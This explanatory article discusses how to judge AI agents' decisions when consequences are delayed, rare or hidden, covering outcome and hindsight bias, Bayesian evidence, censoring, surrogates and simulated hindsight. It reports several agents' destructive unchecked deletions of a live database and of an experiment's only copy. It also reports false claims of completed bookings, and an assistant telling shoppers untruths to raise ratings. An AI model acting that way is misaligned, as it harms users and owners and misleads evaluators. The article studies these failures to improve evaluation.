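# Evaluating AI agents' decisions when consequences are delayed, rare or hidden

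## Decisions, outcomes and what an evaluator can see

Evaluating an AI agent means judging how well software that acts on its own does the work people give it. Developers use evaluations to compare versions of a product, and companies use them to decide what an agent may do without supervision. Evaluators mostly judge by results, such as whether the tests pass, whether the customer got the refund and whether anything broke. This works when the result of a decision comes quickly, happens often enough to measure and is visible to the evaluator. For many decisions, at least one of these conditions doesn't hold. An agent with no recorded failures may then have been lucky, or nobody may have checked for them.

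### Agents, runs and grades

An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a database or a command line. It combines a language model with a scaffold, the software that passes the model's requests to the tools and returns the results. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as taking anywhere from a handful of tool calls to thousands of steps, and ending when the agent judges the task finished or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

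A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task, from instruction to end. Engineers also call it a "trial". The *transcript* of a run records what the agent read, wrote and did. It also includes the model's written reasoning if the developer keeps it. Because a model's output varies, an agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so evaluators usually repeat the task and report the share of runs that pass.

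A grader turns a run into a score. It may be a program, another language model or a person, but on most public benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with agreed criteria for success) it examines only the end of the run and returns pass or fail. For coding agents, the grader is typically a set of software tests. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, gives an agent a reported bug from a Python project and passes the run only if the tests that failed before now succeed and no others break. For agents that change records, the grader usually checks the final state. In τ-bench, where an agent serves a simulated customer, the grader compares the database at the end of the conversation with a target state fixed in advance, as *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) explains. This method accepts any route to the target, which is useful because there are many acceptable ways to handle a customer. But because it doesn't examine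 the steps along the way, it also passes a run that reaches the target by breaking the rules, which is called a corrupt success.

A run's grade can depend heavily on whether the grader checks the agent's final message or the actual outcome. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent ends the conversation by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. If there is no reservation, the run is a false success. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks such as customer support and payments, four systems scored 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points higher when graded on the final reply alone than under a strict grade that also required a correct final state and a valid sequence of steps.

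Even a correct check of the final state reduces a long piece of work to a pass or a fail. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error gets the same score as one that fails by deleting a whole branch of the project's code. An agent can also fail the check despite doing good work. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that allowed a better solution for the customer, though perhaps not for the airline.

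### Good decisions and good results

An agent makes many decisions during a run, such as which tool to call, whether to check something first, whether to ask, and when to stop. *Decision quality* means how good a choice was given the options, information and stakes at the time, regardless of what happened afterwards. Decision analysts regard the distinction between decision quality and outcome as elementary. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) quote the psychologist Ward Edwards, who held that every real decision is a bet, so judging it "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome".

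In one case, Baron and Hershey told their subjects about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. In one version of the story the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. The physician knows the same things in both versions, so the quality of the decision is the same, but the subjects rated it lower when the man died. Psychologists call this error outcome bias.

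To judge a choice in this way, an evaluator has to keep track of who knew what. Baron and Hershey distinguish actor information, which only the decision maker has when choosing, judge information, which only the evaluator has when judging, and joint information, which both have. The result of a decision is normally judge information. When the decision maker is human, much of the actor information remains unknown to the evaluator. An agent's transcript turns much of this into joint information because it lists the files and messages the agent had received before it chose, but it cannot establish how the model interpreted them.

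Grading by results confuses these categories. Helzner (2026) notes in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* that an answer key made of realized outcomes contains different information from what the agent had, so grading against it may penalize a choice that was well structured given the agent's information. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) reports that poker players call this mistake "resulting", and that a play with a 51 percent chance of winning can be correct even though it loses almost half the time.

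A decision can be good or bad, and so can its result, which gives four combinations. Nakayashiki (2026) built an experiment around them in *Lessons from Luck*. An agent has a recurring job, such as exporting data or sending invoices, and two interchangeable tools that cost the same. A log of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs shows a success rate of 80 to 93 percent for one and 50 to 70 percent for the other. Calling the more reliable tool is the good decision, and it remains so after a failure, because Nakayashiki chose the records so that one more result could not change which tool has the higher success rate. The table gives the expected counts for 100 runs with each tool, assuming success rates of 90 and 60 percent.

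| | The job succeeds | The job fails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent calls the 90 percent tool (good decision) | 90 runs: good decision, good result | 10 runs: good decision, bad result |
| Agent calls the 60 percent tool (bad decision) | 60 runs: bad decision, good result | 40 runs: bad decision, bad result |

A pass-or-fail score gives the column and leaves out the row.

Real runs don't fit the table as neatly. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, sorted 2,518 runs from software engineering, computer use and science by whether the agent solved the task and whether human annotators could point to a first mistake. A step counted as a mistake only if it changed something, was wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point, and took the task off any path to a solution unless a later step made up for it. The agent still solved the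 task in 30.5 percent of the runs that contained such a step. These runs belong roughly in the lower left cell of the table, although some of the agents succeeded by noticing and repairing the error rather than by luck. The upper right cell, for sound decisions with bad luck, is harder to fill from their data. About 43 percent of the failed runs had no single decisive mistake, but Rahman and colleagues describe these as failures that built up gradually.

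### Delayed, rare and hidden outcomes

A *delayed outcome* is a result that the evaluator learns about only after having to judge the decision, either because it has not happened yet or because it has not yet been reported. *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Helzner, 2026) gives the example of a system that sends some insurance claims to ordinary handling and others to specialists. It may take months or years to learn whether a claim ends in litigation or the claimant's condition develops unexpectedly, and the insurer may have to decide long before then whether to keep the system.

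Even very short delays can matter. A service may acknowledge an agent's request to change a record but apply the change a moment later, so a grader that checks in between finds the old value. In *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) use the term "outcome finality" for the condition that rules this out, which is that no later event can change the result the grade is meant to report.

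A *rare outcome* is a result so infrequent that the runs under review will probably contain none. Rarity therefore depends on the number of runs as well as on the event. Suppose a refund agent pays twice whenever two messages from a customer arrive in the same second, and this happens once in 5,000 conversations. The double payment is a rare outcome for a reviewer with 200 transcripts, but an accountant who sees a million conversations a year would find several a week.

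A *hidden outcome* is one that has happened but that the evaluator does not observe. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project and cleared the largest directory it could find. The agent then finished the project, and the benchmark scored the run as solved. But the directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and weeks of computation were lost. Whether an outcome is hidden depends on the observer. The experiment's owner would discover the loss on opening the directory, but a grader that examines only the finished project never would. The *detection rate* is the share of bad outcomes that the evaluator ever learns of.

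Some hidden results come to light, often late. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documented 22 incidents in a personal-assistant system that had been running continuously since March 2026. The incidents went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days while all the automated indicators stayed green. In one, an error page entered a language model's input, and the model turned it into an analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The user received this analysis as a routine digest. The incidents all come from one system, which Wu both built and operates. More importantly, the collection can contain only failures that somebody eventually noticed, so it can't be used to estimate how many were never noticed.

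An evaluator can observe a delayed outcome by waiting and a rare one by running the agent enough times. Neither method reveals a hidden outcome, which someone has to look for. An evaluator with no bad results on record cannot tell from that alone whether the agent decided well or whether bad outcomes are delayed, rare or hidden.

### Two agents that migrate databases

An invented example combines all three. A company has two agents that migrate databases from one system to another. Each agent saves a backup before it starts. Occasionally a migration fails partway, and the agent restores the old database from the backup. If the backup is incomplete, the restored database is missing records but still runs normally. Before changing anything, the careful agent tests the backup by restoring it on a spare machine and comparing it with the original, while the careless agent skips this test.

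The careful agent loses records in 1 of 20,000 migrations, and the careless agent in 1 of 2,000. The company discovers only 30 percent of the losses, on average 90 days after the migration. All of these figures are invented.

At the end of each run, a grader checks that the database is up and that the company's applications can read from it and write to it. Both agents pass almost every time, and a run can pass even if a few records are missing. Both agents rarely lose records. The company never discovers most of the losses, and it usually discovers the rest long after the grade. Still, if the test costs little compared with what the records are worth, skipping it is a bad decision in every migration, including the great majority that end well.

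By contrast, a real loss in April 2026 was impossible to miss. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, reports that a coding agent deleted the live database and recent backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the cloud provider, Railway. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was trying to fix a credential mismatch and deleted a storage volume without checking whether the live system used it. The company's founder, Jer Crane, spent hours with customers rebuilding bookings from payment records and calendars.

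Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the agent, because Railway's interface required no confirmation and the backups were on the same volume as the data. If the volume had really been separate from the live system, an evaluator could have mistaken the same unchecked deletion for a routine repair.

### Three ways to review a decision

*Outcome review* means judging decisions by their observed results. A reviewer would compare the two migration agents' recorded losses, but over a short period both agents may have none.

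*Process review* judges decisions by the steps shown in the transcript. Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, describe it as adding the "how" to the "what". A reviewer would check each transcript for the restore test, and could do so on the day of the migration.

In an *information review*, the reviewer judges a decision by what the agent knew, what it believed as a result, and what it could have found out with reasonable effort. Here the reviewer would ask what evidence each agent had that its backup was complete, and whether the missing evidence was worth the time a restore test takes.

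## What a good or bad result says about the decision behind it

Outcome review treats a good result as a sign of a good decision. Decision analysts agree that it can be a sign, but they deny that it is part of what makes the decision good. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An agent can base a choice only on what is available when it chooses.
2. The quality of the choice therefore depends only on how well the agent used what was available.
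3. The result also depends on facts that were not available.
4. Two choices of equal quality can therefore have different results, and the result is no part of the quality of either.

The second step is the easiest to dispute, since people often call a decision bad only because it turned out badly. Baron and Hershey defend the narrower meaning of "bad decision" by asking how an evaluation could help anyone choose better. People can't follow advice to pick whichever option will turn out well unless they can foresee the outcome.

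Decision theory expresses the same point in a formula. The expected utility of an option *a* is

EU(a) = Σ P(s | I) × U(a, s)

The expected utility of an action *a* is the sum of P(s | I) × U(a, s) over the possible states of the world *s*. P(s | I) is the probability of a state given *I*, the information the agent has when choosing, and U(a, s) measures how good the result is if the agent chooses *a* and *s* is the true state. A choice is good if its expected utility is at least as high as that of the alternatives. The observed result corresponds to only one term of the sum, the one for the true state. Learning the true state later doesn't change what the agent knew when it chose.

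In Baron and Hershey's heart case, the patient can expect 10 more years without the operation. If the life expectancy of 70 applies to patients who survive the operation, the operation gives him 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years on average, not counting the relief from pain.

### What an evaluator can learn from results

The argument is strongest when the evaluator already knows everything the decision maker knew. Evaluators rarely do, and Baron and Hershey accept that a result can then be indirect evidence about the decision.

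A result can be evidence of what the decision maker knew. If a reviewer doesn't know how likely a bad result looked at the time, the fact that it happened is some reason to think it looked likely. Baron and Hershey consider it reasonable, without other information, to presume that a disaster such as a space shuttle accident came from a bad decision. This presumption weakens as the reviewer learns more. If a migration agent loses a company's customer records, the company has reason to suspect that the agent skipped the restore test. It has much less reason if the transcript shows that the agent ran the test properly and the backup passed.

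People can also learn probabilities from repeated results. Baron and Hershey illustrate this with a deck that has an unknown share of red cards, so each draw gives some information about the share. Drawing from an ordinary deck and putting each card back gives none, because everyone knows that half the cards are red. This learning needs a series of similar decisions, and it improves the later ones without changing the quality of the earlier ones. An agent that picks an unreliable tool before anyone has a record of its failures may have chosen well, but picking it again after 20 failures, with a better tool available, would be a bad decision.

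There are also practical reasons to hold decision makers responsible for their results. Baron and Hershey think it generally makes sense to punish worse consequences more severely, because it is hard to establish what someone knew and the severity of the harm is a clue to how negligent they were. Even when the facts are known, this rule may set a clearer precedent. They add that results are especially useful when decision makers have a motive to deceive evaluators about what they knew. A language model can write a plausible justification for almost any action, so evaluators have a similar reason not to rely on an agent's account of a run.

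These are reasons to hold someone responsible for the harm, in practice the company that built or runs the agent, but they don't show that the choice was bad. Holding a company responsible also works only if someone discovers the harm. In the migration example, the company discovers 30 percent of the losses. A developer that pays only for those losses has less reason to make its agent run restore tests than one that pays for all of them.

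### Outcome bias

People give results more weight than these considerations justify. To show this, Baron and Hershey had to rule out the legitimate reasons for considering the result, so they gave their subjects the relevant probabilities and reminded them to evaluate "the decision itself, the quality of thinking that went into it". The subjects, 20 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania, rated the decisions in 15 medical cases on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to -3 (incorrect and inexcusable). They rated the physician's decision to perform the heart operation 0.85 on average when the patient survived and -0.05 when he died. Across the seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, decisions with good results scored 0.70 points higher on average.

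Because each subject rated both versions, many remembered their first answer and repeated it. Subjects gave equal ratings in 46 percent of the pairs, which suggests that the design understated the effect. Baron and Hershey also asked the last eight subjects whether the outcome should count. Seven said it should not, but their ratings showed the same bias.

Subjects might take a patient's death as a sign that the physician overlooked something the description left out. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey ran a further experiment with gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel, where subjects had all the relevant information. In one case, a man gives up a certain $200 for an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from -30 to 30, subjects rated his decision 7.5 on average when he won and -6.5 when he lost.

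The bias also affected whom people trusted to decide for them. In another experiment, 111 students imagined that a classmate was drawing cards on behalf of both of them, with $20 each for a red card and nothing for a black one. In one version, the classmate drew first from a mystery deck with an unknown share of red cards, then switched to an ordinary deck. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests the mystery deck is poor, but not after a red one, so a classmate who lost the first draw made the better decision by switching. But when the classmate won both draws, 13 students became more willing to let them choose and 1 became less willing, while when the classmate lost both, 3 became more willing and 12 less. A company that gives more freedom to whichever agent has had the better results risks the same mistake.

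Later studies have confirmed the effect in samples much larger than the original twenty subjects. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, registered their hypotheses in advance and repeated the heart case with 692 participants recruited online. Each participant saw only one version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient had made the decision, the difference was 0.77 standard deviations. The heart case also appears in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from more than 2,000 people, who rated the decision 1.66 on average after success and 0.88 after failure.

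In the replication by Aiyer and colleagues, most of the participants thought that the outcome should count, unlike Baron and Hershey's eight subjects. Some of them may have been using "good decision" in its everyday sense, in which case part of the difference is a disagreement about what the phrase means. The 44 participants who said that the outcome should probably or definitely not count provide a cleaner test. Their ratings still differed by 0.64 standard deviations between success and failure, although with so few people the 95 percent interval runs from 0.21 to 1.08. Aiyer and colleagues had no group that rated the decision without learning the result, so they can't tell whether success raises the ratings or failure lowers them.

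Knowing the outcome can also sway professional reviewers. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 cases in which anesthesia had harmed a patient. For each they wrote a second version, identical except that a temporary injury became permanent or a permanent one temporary. They divided the versions between 112 practicing anesthesiologists, who didn't know the purpose of the study, and asked whether the care had been appropriate. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points. In ordinary work, a reviewer might infer from a severe injury that the file leaves something out, but that inference would have been a mistake here because the researchers had invented the alternative injuries.

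A shared bias can make reviewers look reliable by leading them to agree. In *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, Cooper summarizes a talk by Cheney about a study in which pairs of reviewers independently judged the same malpractice claims. Their agreement was fair to good when the injury was permanent but only slight when it was temporary. This may be because a permanent injury inclines both reviewers to find fault. Similarly, if graders all know how an agent's run ended, their agreement may reflect the ending as much as the quality of the agent's decisions.

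Language models can carry the same error from one run to the next. Nakayashiki had 11 models write a lesson from a run in which the more reliable of two tools had failed by chance. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson, the last result and a log of both tools' records, and chose a tool for the next run. These sessions picked the less reliable tool 11.6 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent when they read an irrelevant note instead of the lesson. Most of the effect came from cases where the log didn't include a statement that failures were independent. In those cases, a recent failure could reasonably be taken as evidence of a continuing fault, so not every such choice was a clear mistake. The effect also varied widely between models and was small or absent in five of the 11.

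Nakayashiki then added three sentences to the writing instructions, telling the model to judge whether the decision had been sound given what was known beforehand, and to recommend a change only if it had not been. The rate fell to 7.5 percent, so the addition helped, but most of the problem remained.

### Hindsight bias

Outcome bias can occur even when the evaluator has the probabilities right, as the subjects in the heart case did. In *hindsight bias*, which can add to outcome bias, learning the result makes the evaluator think it was more predictable than it was. Suppose a reviewer learns that a migration agent's backup was incomplete. Hindsight bias would lead the reviewer to overestimate how likely this looked beforehand, while outcome bias could lead them to rate the decision lower because the loss occurred, even if they estimated the risk correctly.

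In a classic 1975 study, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), Fischhoff gave students short descriptions of little-known events, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked for the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Each of the other groups also read that one of the four outcomes had occurred, which in most cases was false. Students who read only the description gave a British victory a probability of 33.8 percent on average, while those who also read that the British had won gave it 57.2 percent. In all 24 such comparisons, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

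The students also changed their minds about which facts mattered. Those who believed the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after sharp reverses, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it less. Similarly, a reviewer who already knows about a failure may pick out a warning in the transcript that was one of dozens of unremarkable messages at the time.

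Telling people to ignore the result hardly helped in Fischhoff's second experiment. Students who were asked to answer as if they didn't know what had happened still gave the reported outcome a probability 9.2 points higher than students who had never learned of it. But the evidence is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two failed replications and one successful one, which repeated this second experiment with 890 participants. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who first estimated the probability of the actual outcome with hindsight gave it 58.9 percent on average. When then asked for a foresight estimate, they lowered it to 49.2 percent, a drop about as large as the usual bias. Some people can apparently correct for what they have learned, at least when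 asked.

Models that grade other models' runs may need the same caution. Nakayashiki cites an experiment by Almeida and colleagues (2024) on judgments of legal responsibility, in which language models showed much larger hindsight effects than people did.

### How much a clean record proves

An evaluator who avoids both biases still has to decide how much weight a result deserves as evidence about an agent. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

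odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. If the two probabilities are almost the same, the ratio is close to 1 and the result should hardly change anyone's mind.

Both probabilities are needed to tell how strong the evidence is. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk and gave a model judge only the customer's request and the final reply. The judge flagged 45 percent of the runs in which the fault had not spoiled the outcome, and about 40 percent of the same runs without the fault. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.1, so a flag from this judge is very weak evidence that such a fault is present.

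The migration example shows how the rule applies to a clean record. Suppose the company uses one of the two agents but doesn't know which, and has kept no transcripts that would show whether the agent tests its backups. The company starts by considering both equally likely, so the odds that it has the careless agent are 1 to 1. The careless agent loses records in 1 of 2,000 migrations and the careful one in 1 of 20,000. After 500 migrations, nobody has reported a loss.

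We first assume that the company notices every loss immediately. The probability of 500 migrations without a loss is (1 − 1/2,000)^500 = 0.779 for the careless agent and (1 − 1/20,000)^500 = 0.975 for the careful one. The ratio of the first to the second, the likelihood ratio, is 0.80. The odds that the agent is careless therefore fall from 1 to 0.80, which corresponds to a probability of 0.80 / 1.80, or 44.4 percent. Even with perfect visibility, the clean record is weak evidence of care, because a careless agent would also have a clean record more than three-quarters of the time.

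Now assume that only 30 percent of losses are ever reported, and that the company waits long enough to receive all of those reports. The probability that a migration leads to a reported loss is then 0.3/2,000 for the careless agent and 0.3/20,000 for the careful one. The chance of 500 migrations without a report is 0.928 for the careless agent and 0.993 for the careful one. The likelihood ratio is 0.935, and the probability that the company has the careless agent is 48.3 percent.

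Finally, suppose the company can't wait and reviews each migration after 30 days. Losses that eventually come to light take 90 days on average to do so. If each of these has the same chance of being discovered on any day until it is found, discovery times follow an exponential distribution, and the share discovered within *t* days is 1 − e^(−t/90). After 30 days, that share is 28.3 percent. Only 30 percent of losses ever come to light, so at the review the company knows of 0.3 × 0.283, or 8.5 percent, of all losses. The same calculation as before gives probabilities of 0.979 and 0.998 and a likelihood ratio of 0.981.

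| What the company can see | No reported loss, careless agent | No reported loss, careful agent | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the agent is careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every loss, immediately | 0.779 | 0.975 | 0.80 | 44.4% |
| 30 percent of losses, after a long wait | 0.928 | 0.993 | 0.935 | 48.3% |
| 8.5 percent of losses, after 30 days | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.981 | 49.5% |

In the last case, 500 migrations without a reported loss have lowered the probability only from 50 percent to 49.5 percent. A clean track record can be almost uninformative, even when one agent loses records ten times as often as the other. To lower the probability to 5 percent, the company would need about 6,500 clean migrations if it noticed every loss immediately, and about 77,000 if it reviewed each migration after 30 days. These figures assume that losses occur independently. If losses cluster, for instance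 because one unusual database format causes most of them, a clean track record of the same length is usually even weaker evidence.

A reported loss is much stronger evidence. The careless agent is ten times as likely to cause one in any given migration, so in all three cases, exactly one report in 500 migrations raises the probability that the agent is careless from 50 percent to about 90 percent. A low detection rate hardly weakens this evidence, but it makes reports rare. By the 30-day reviews, the chance that the careless agent's 500 migrations have produced a report is only about 2 percent.

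The calculation also assumes that the company discovers the same share of both agents' losses, which may be wrong. A careful agent may also check the restored database and report what is missing. If it reported all of its losses and the company discovered only 10 percent of the careless agent's, the company would learn of one loss per 20,000 migrations with either agent. A clean record or a known loss would then not help the company tell which agent it has.

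## Judging decisions before their consequences arrive

In the migration example, a company that reviewed each migration after 30 days knew of only 8.5 percent of the losses. Most of the others would never be discovered, but some would be discovered later. Delay makes outcomes harder to review because many results haven't arrived by the time of the review, and when a bad result arrives, the evaluator may be unable to tell which of the agent's earlier steps caused it.

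### Results still outstanding

Statisticians call a case *censored* when observation stops before the outcome is known. A 30-day-old migration with no reported loss is censored because the company knows only that no loss has surfaced within 30 days. Early counts include such cases as successes, which inflates every agent's measured success rate, especially for the newest agents.

Suppose two departments use different versions of the migration agent. The versions lose records equally often and handle the same number of migrations a day, but the first department started a year ago and the second 30 days ago. Discovery again takes 90 days on average, with the same distribution as before. The first department has already learned of about 76 percent of the losses that will ever surface from its migrations so far, and the second has learned of about 15 percent, so the second department's version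 appears to lose records only a fifth as often per migration.

A fair comparison gives both versions the same time. The company could count only losses reported within 30 days of a migration, and only for migrations at least 30 days old, but the newer version has hardly any of these yet. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method in medical statistics, also makes use of younger cases. For each day *i* after a migration, it divides the number of losses discovered on that day, dᵢ, by the number of migrations that the company has observed up to that day without discovering a loss, nᵢ. The estimated probability of getting through *t* days without a discovered loss is the product over all days up to *t*:

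S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ)

The method counts each migration for as long as the company has observed it. It assumes that recent migrations carry the same risk as older ones, which would be wrong if the company gave a new agent the easy databases first. It also gives no estimate beyond the age of the oldest migration.

The company could also estimate how long reports usually take and correct its count, but the reports it already has would make the delay look too short. After 30 days, the second department's reports so far have taken only about nine days on average to arrive, because any that take longer than 30 days are still missing. From that average, the department could easily conclude that almost every loss has been reported.

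Censoring can also determine which decisions are scored. In *ReLiveGym*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents forecast 60 questions about elections, conflicts and the economy over 31 days, but only the 35 questions that resolved in that time counted toward the score. These may be easier or harder than questions that take longer to resolve, so the score may not apply to the other 25. For those, an evaluator can at least check whether the agent's forecasts are consistent with one another.

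### Tracing a late result to an earlier step

When a run of 50 steps fails, the failure alone doesn't show which step caused it. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, this is called the *credit assignment* problem. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains how it affects GRPO, a common training method. GRPO runs the agent several times on the same task, compares each run's final reward with the group's average, and gives every step in a run the same credit. A pointless step in a successful run therefore gets as much credit as the step that made the run succeed.

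Other methods train a *critic*, a model that predicts the final reward from an unfinished run. If the prediction rises after an action, the action gets credit. This works only if the critic can tell better actions from worse ones. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *From Outcomes to Steps*. They stopped runs at various points, sampled several possible next actions at each point, and continued the run several times from every action. They used the average reward of each action's continuations as its reference value, then checked how often the critic ranked pairs of actions in the same order as the reference values.

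The tests used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop, with critics trained using PPO, a standard method. The critics ranked actions better than chance near the end of a run, but their accuracy was close to chance far from the end. Their predictions of the final reward also got worse farther from the end, but a critic that could still predict the reward to some extent could fail to tell which action was better.

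Some of this decline may come from noise in the reference values, which are averages over a few continuations. If an early action hardly changes the chance of success, this noise alone will push the agreement toward 50 percent. But an evaluator who wants to know which early step mattered faces the same difficulty.

To improve the critic, Liu, Kai and colleagues added a second output that predicts the probability *p* that the run will succeed. Each action gets credit for the resulting change in *p*, pₜ₊₁ − pₜ, and for later changes at a declining weight. Training gives this signal less influence when the predictions have been inaccurate. In their main tests, success rates were up to 4.1 percentage points higher than with the strongest competing method.

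### Early measurements in place of late results

A predicted probability of success is a *surrogate*, an early measurement used in place of a later result. Medical researchers have long used surrogates, such as blood pressure in place of strokes, because trials that wait for the real outcome can take years.

A surrogate has to do more than correlate with the outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, set out the condition that makes it safe to replace one with the other. Once the surrogate is known, knowing which treatment a patient received must add nothing to the prediction of the final outcome. With W for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the final outcome, the condition is

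P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

The surrogate must also help predict Y. Together, these requirements mean the treatment affects the outcome only in ways the surrogate captures. For AI agents, W is the choice of agent. The grader's check in the migration example is a surrogate that fails the condition, because among migrations that pass it, the careless agent still loses records more often.

A single measurement rarely captures everything, so Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. Their method has three steps:

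1. In older data that include the final outcome, estimate how the outcome depends on the early measurements S and on background characteristics X. The result is a prediction, h(S, X) = E[Y | S, X], called the surrogate index.
2. Run a new experiment that assigns the treatment at random, and record only the early measurements and the background characteristics.
3. Calculate the index for everyone in the experiment. The difference between the two groups' averages is the estimated effect on the final outcome.

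Helzner's example of a system that routes insurance claims shows how this could work for an AI agent. Suppose that, in past data, 20 percent of claims with a complaint in the first month ended in litigation, compared with 2 percent of the rest. The insurer assigns new claims at random to an old and a new agent. Complaints follow 15 percent of the old agent's claims and 10 percent of the new agent's. The predicted litigation rate is 0.15 × 20 + 0.85 × 2 = 4.7 percent for the old agent and 0.10 × 20 + 0.90 × 2 = 3.8 percent for the new one, so the insurer can choose the new agent after a month. (These figures are invented.)

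The estimate assumes that Prentice's condition holds, now given both S and X, and that the old relationship between early measurements and outcomes still holds in the experiment. Both assumptions could fail here. Suppose the new agent reduces complaints by sending claimants reassuring but inaccurate messages, and 4 percent rather than 2 percent of its claims without complaints end in litigation. Its true litigation rate is then 5.6 percent, and the insurer has chosen the worse agent.

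Athey and colleagues tested their method on a California job-training program, using nine years of employment records. With employment in the first year and a half as the surrogate, they could have estimated the program's effect on average employment over the nine years with standard errors 35 percent smaller than those from the full records. However, early complaints about an agent are less closely related to eventual lawsuits than early employment is to later employment, which is the same kind of measurement.

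The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is the classic case of a surrogate that failed. After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those beats. Doctors were already prescribing such drugs, expecting them to save lives. The trial took patients whose extra beats a drug had been shown to suppress and randomly assigned them to one of the drugs or a placebo. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported in *Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo* that after ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 percent).

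The drugs suppressed the extra heartbeats, which were the surrogate measure, but more than doubled the death rate. They must have also affected survival in some other way, which no measurement of those beats could have revealed. Similarly, an agent trained to score well on an early measurement may improve that measurement without improving the outcome.

### Simulated consequences

User satisfaction is a common surrogate of this kind. Developers often train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people, or models used in their place, rate the assistant's answers, usually right after the conversation. At that point, the rating depends on how the user expects things to turn out, and the assistant's words influence that expectation.

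Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing evaluators a simulated future before they rate the advice. They distinguish two ways of valuing an interaction:

foresight value = E[U(s)], with *s* drawn from the user's beliefs

hindsight value = E[U(s)], with *s* drawn from a separate world model

U(s) is the user's expected utility if *s* is the true state of the world. The assistant can raise the foresight value by making the user too optimistic. It can't raise the hindsight value this way if the world model, which simulates what happens next, never receives the conversation. The world model may be wrong, but the assistant's advice doesn't influence its errors, so training gives the assistant no reason to distort the user's expectations.

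Liang and colleagues tested this with assistants that advised on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each shopping task offered three products, and only the assistant could see their full details. A larger language model played the user, who asked questions, chose a product or none, and rated the assistant. In the hindsight version, the simulated user learned whether the product met its requirement before rating the assistant. Utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid.

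As the assistant trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but utility fell below zero. In one example, it claimed that two of three televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, when none did. The assistant trained with hindsight correctly said that none had it.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people. Half used an assistant trained on immediate ratings, and the rest used one trained with hindsight. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy a product. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted each return as regret.

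| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings hardly differ, so an evaluator relying on them would have missed the difference between the assistants. The study gives good evidence that revealing consequences removes a motive to mislead, but weaker evidence that models can simulate distant consequences, because the "future" was mainly a product detail that the experimenters already had in a table. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long, multi-stage processes. For example, an evaluator who simulated the months after a database migration would learn of missing records only if the simulation included the possibility of an incomplete backup.

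### Judging finished runs in hindsight

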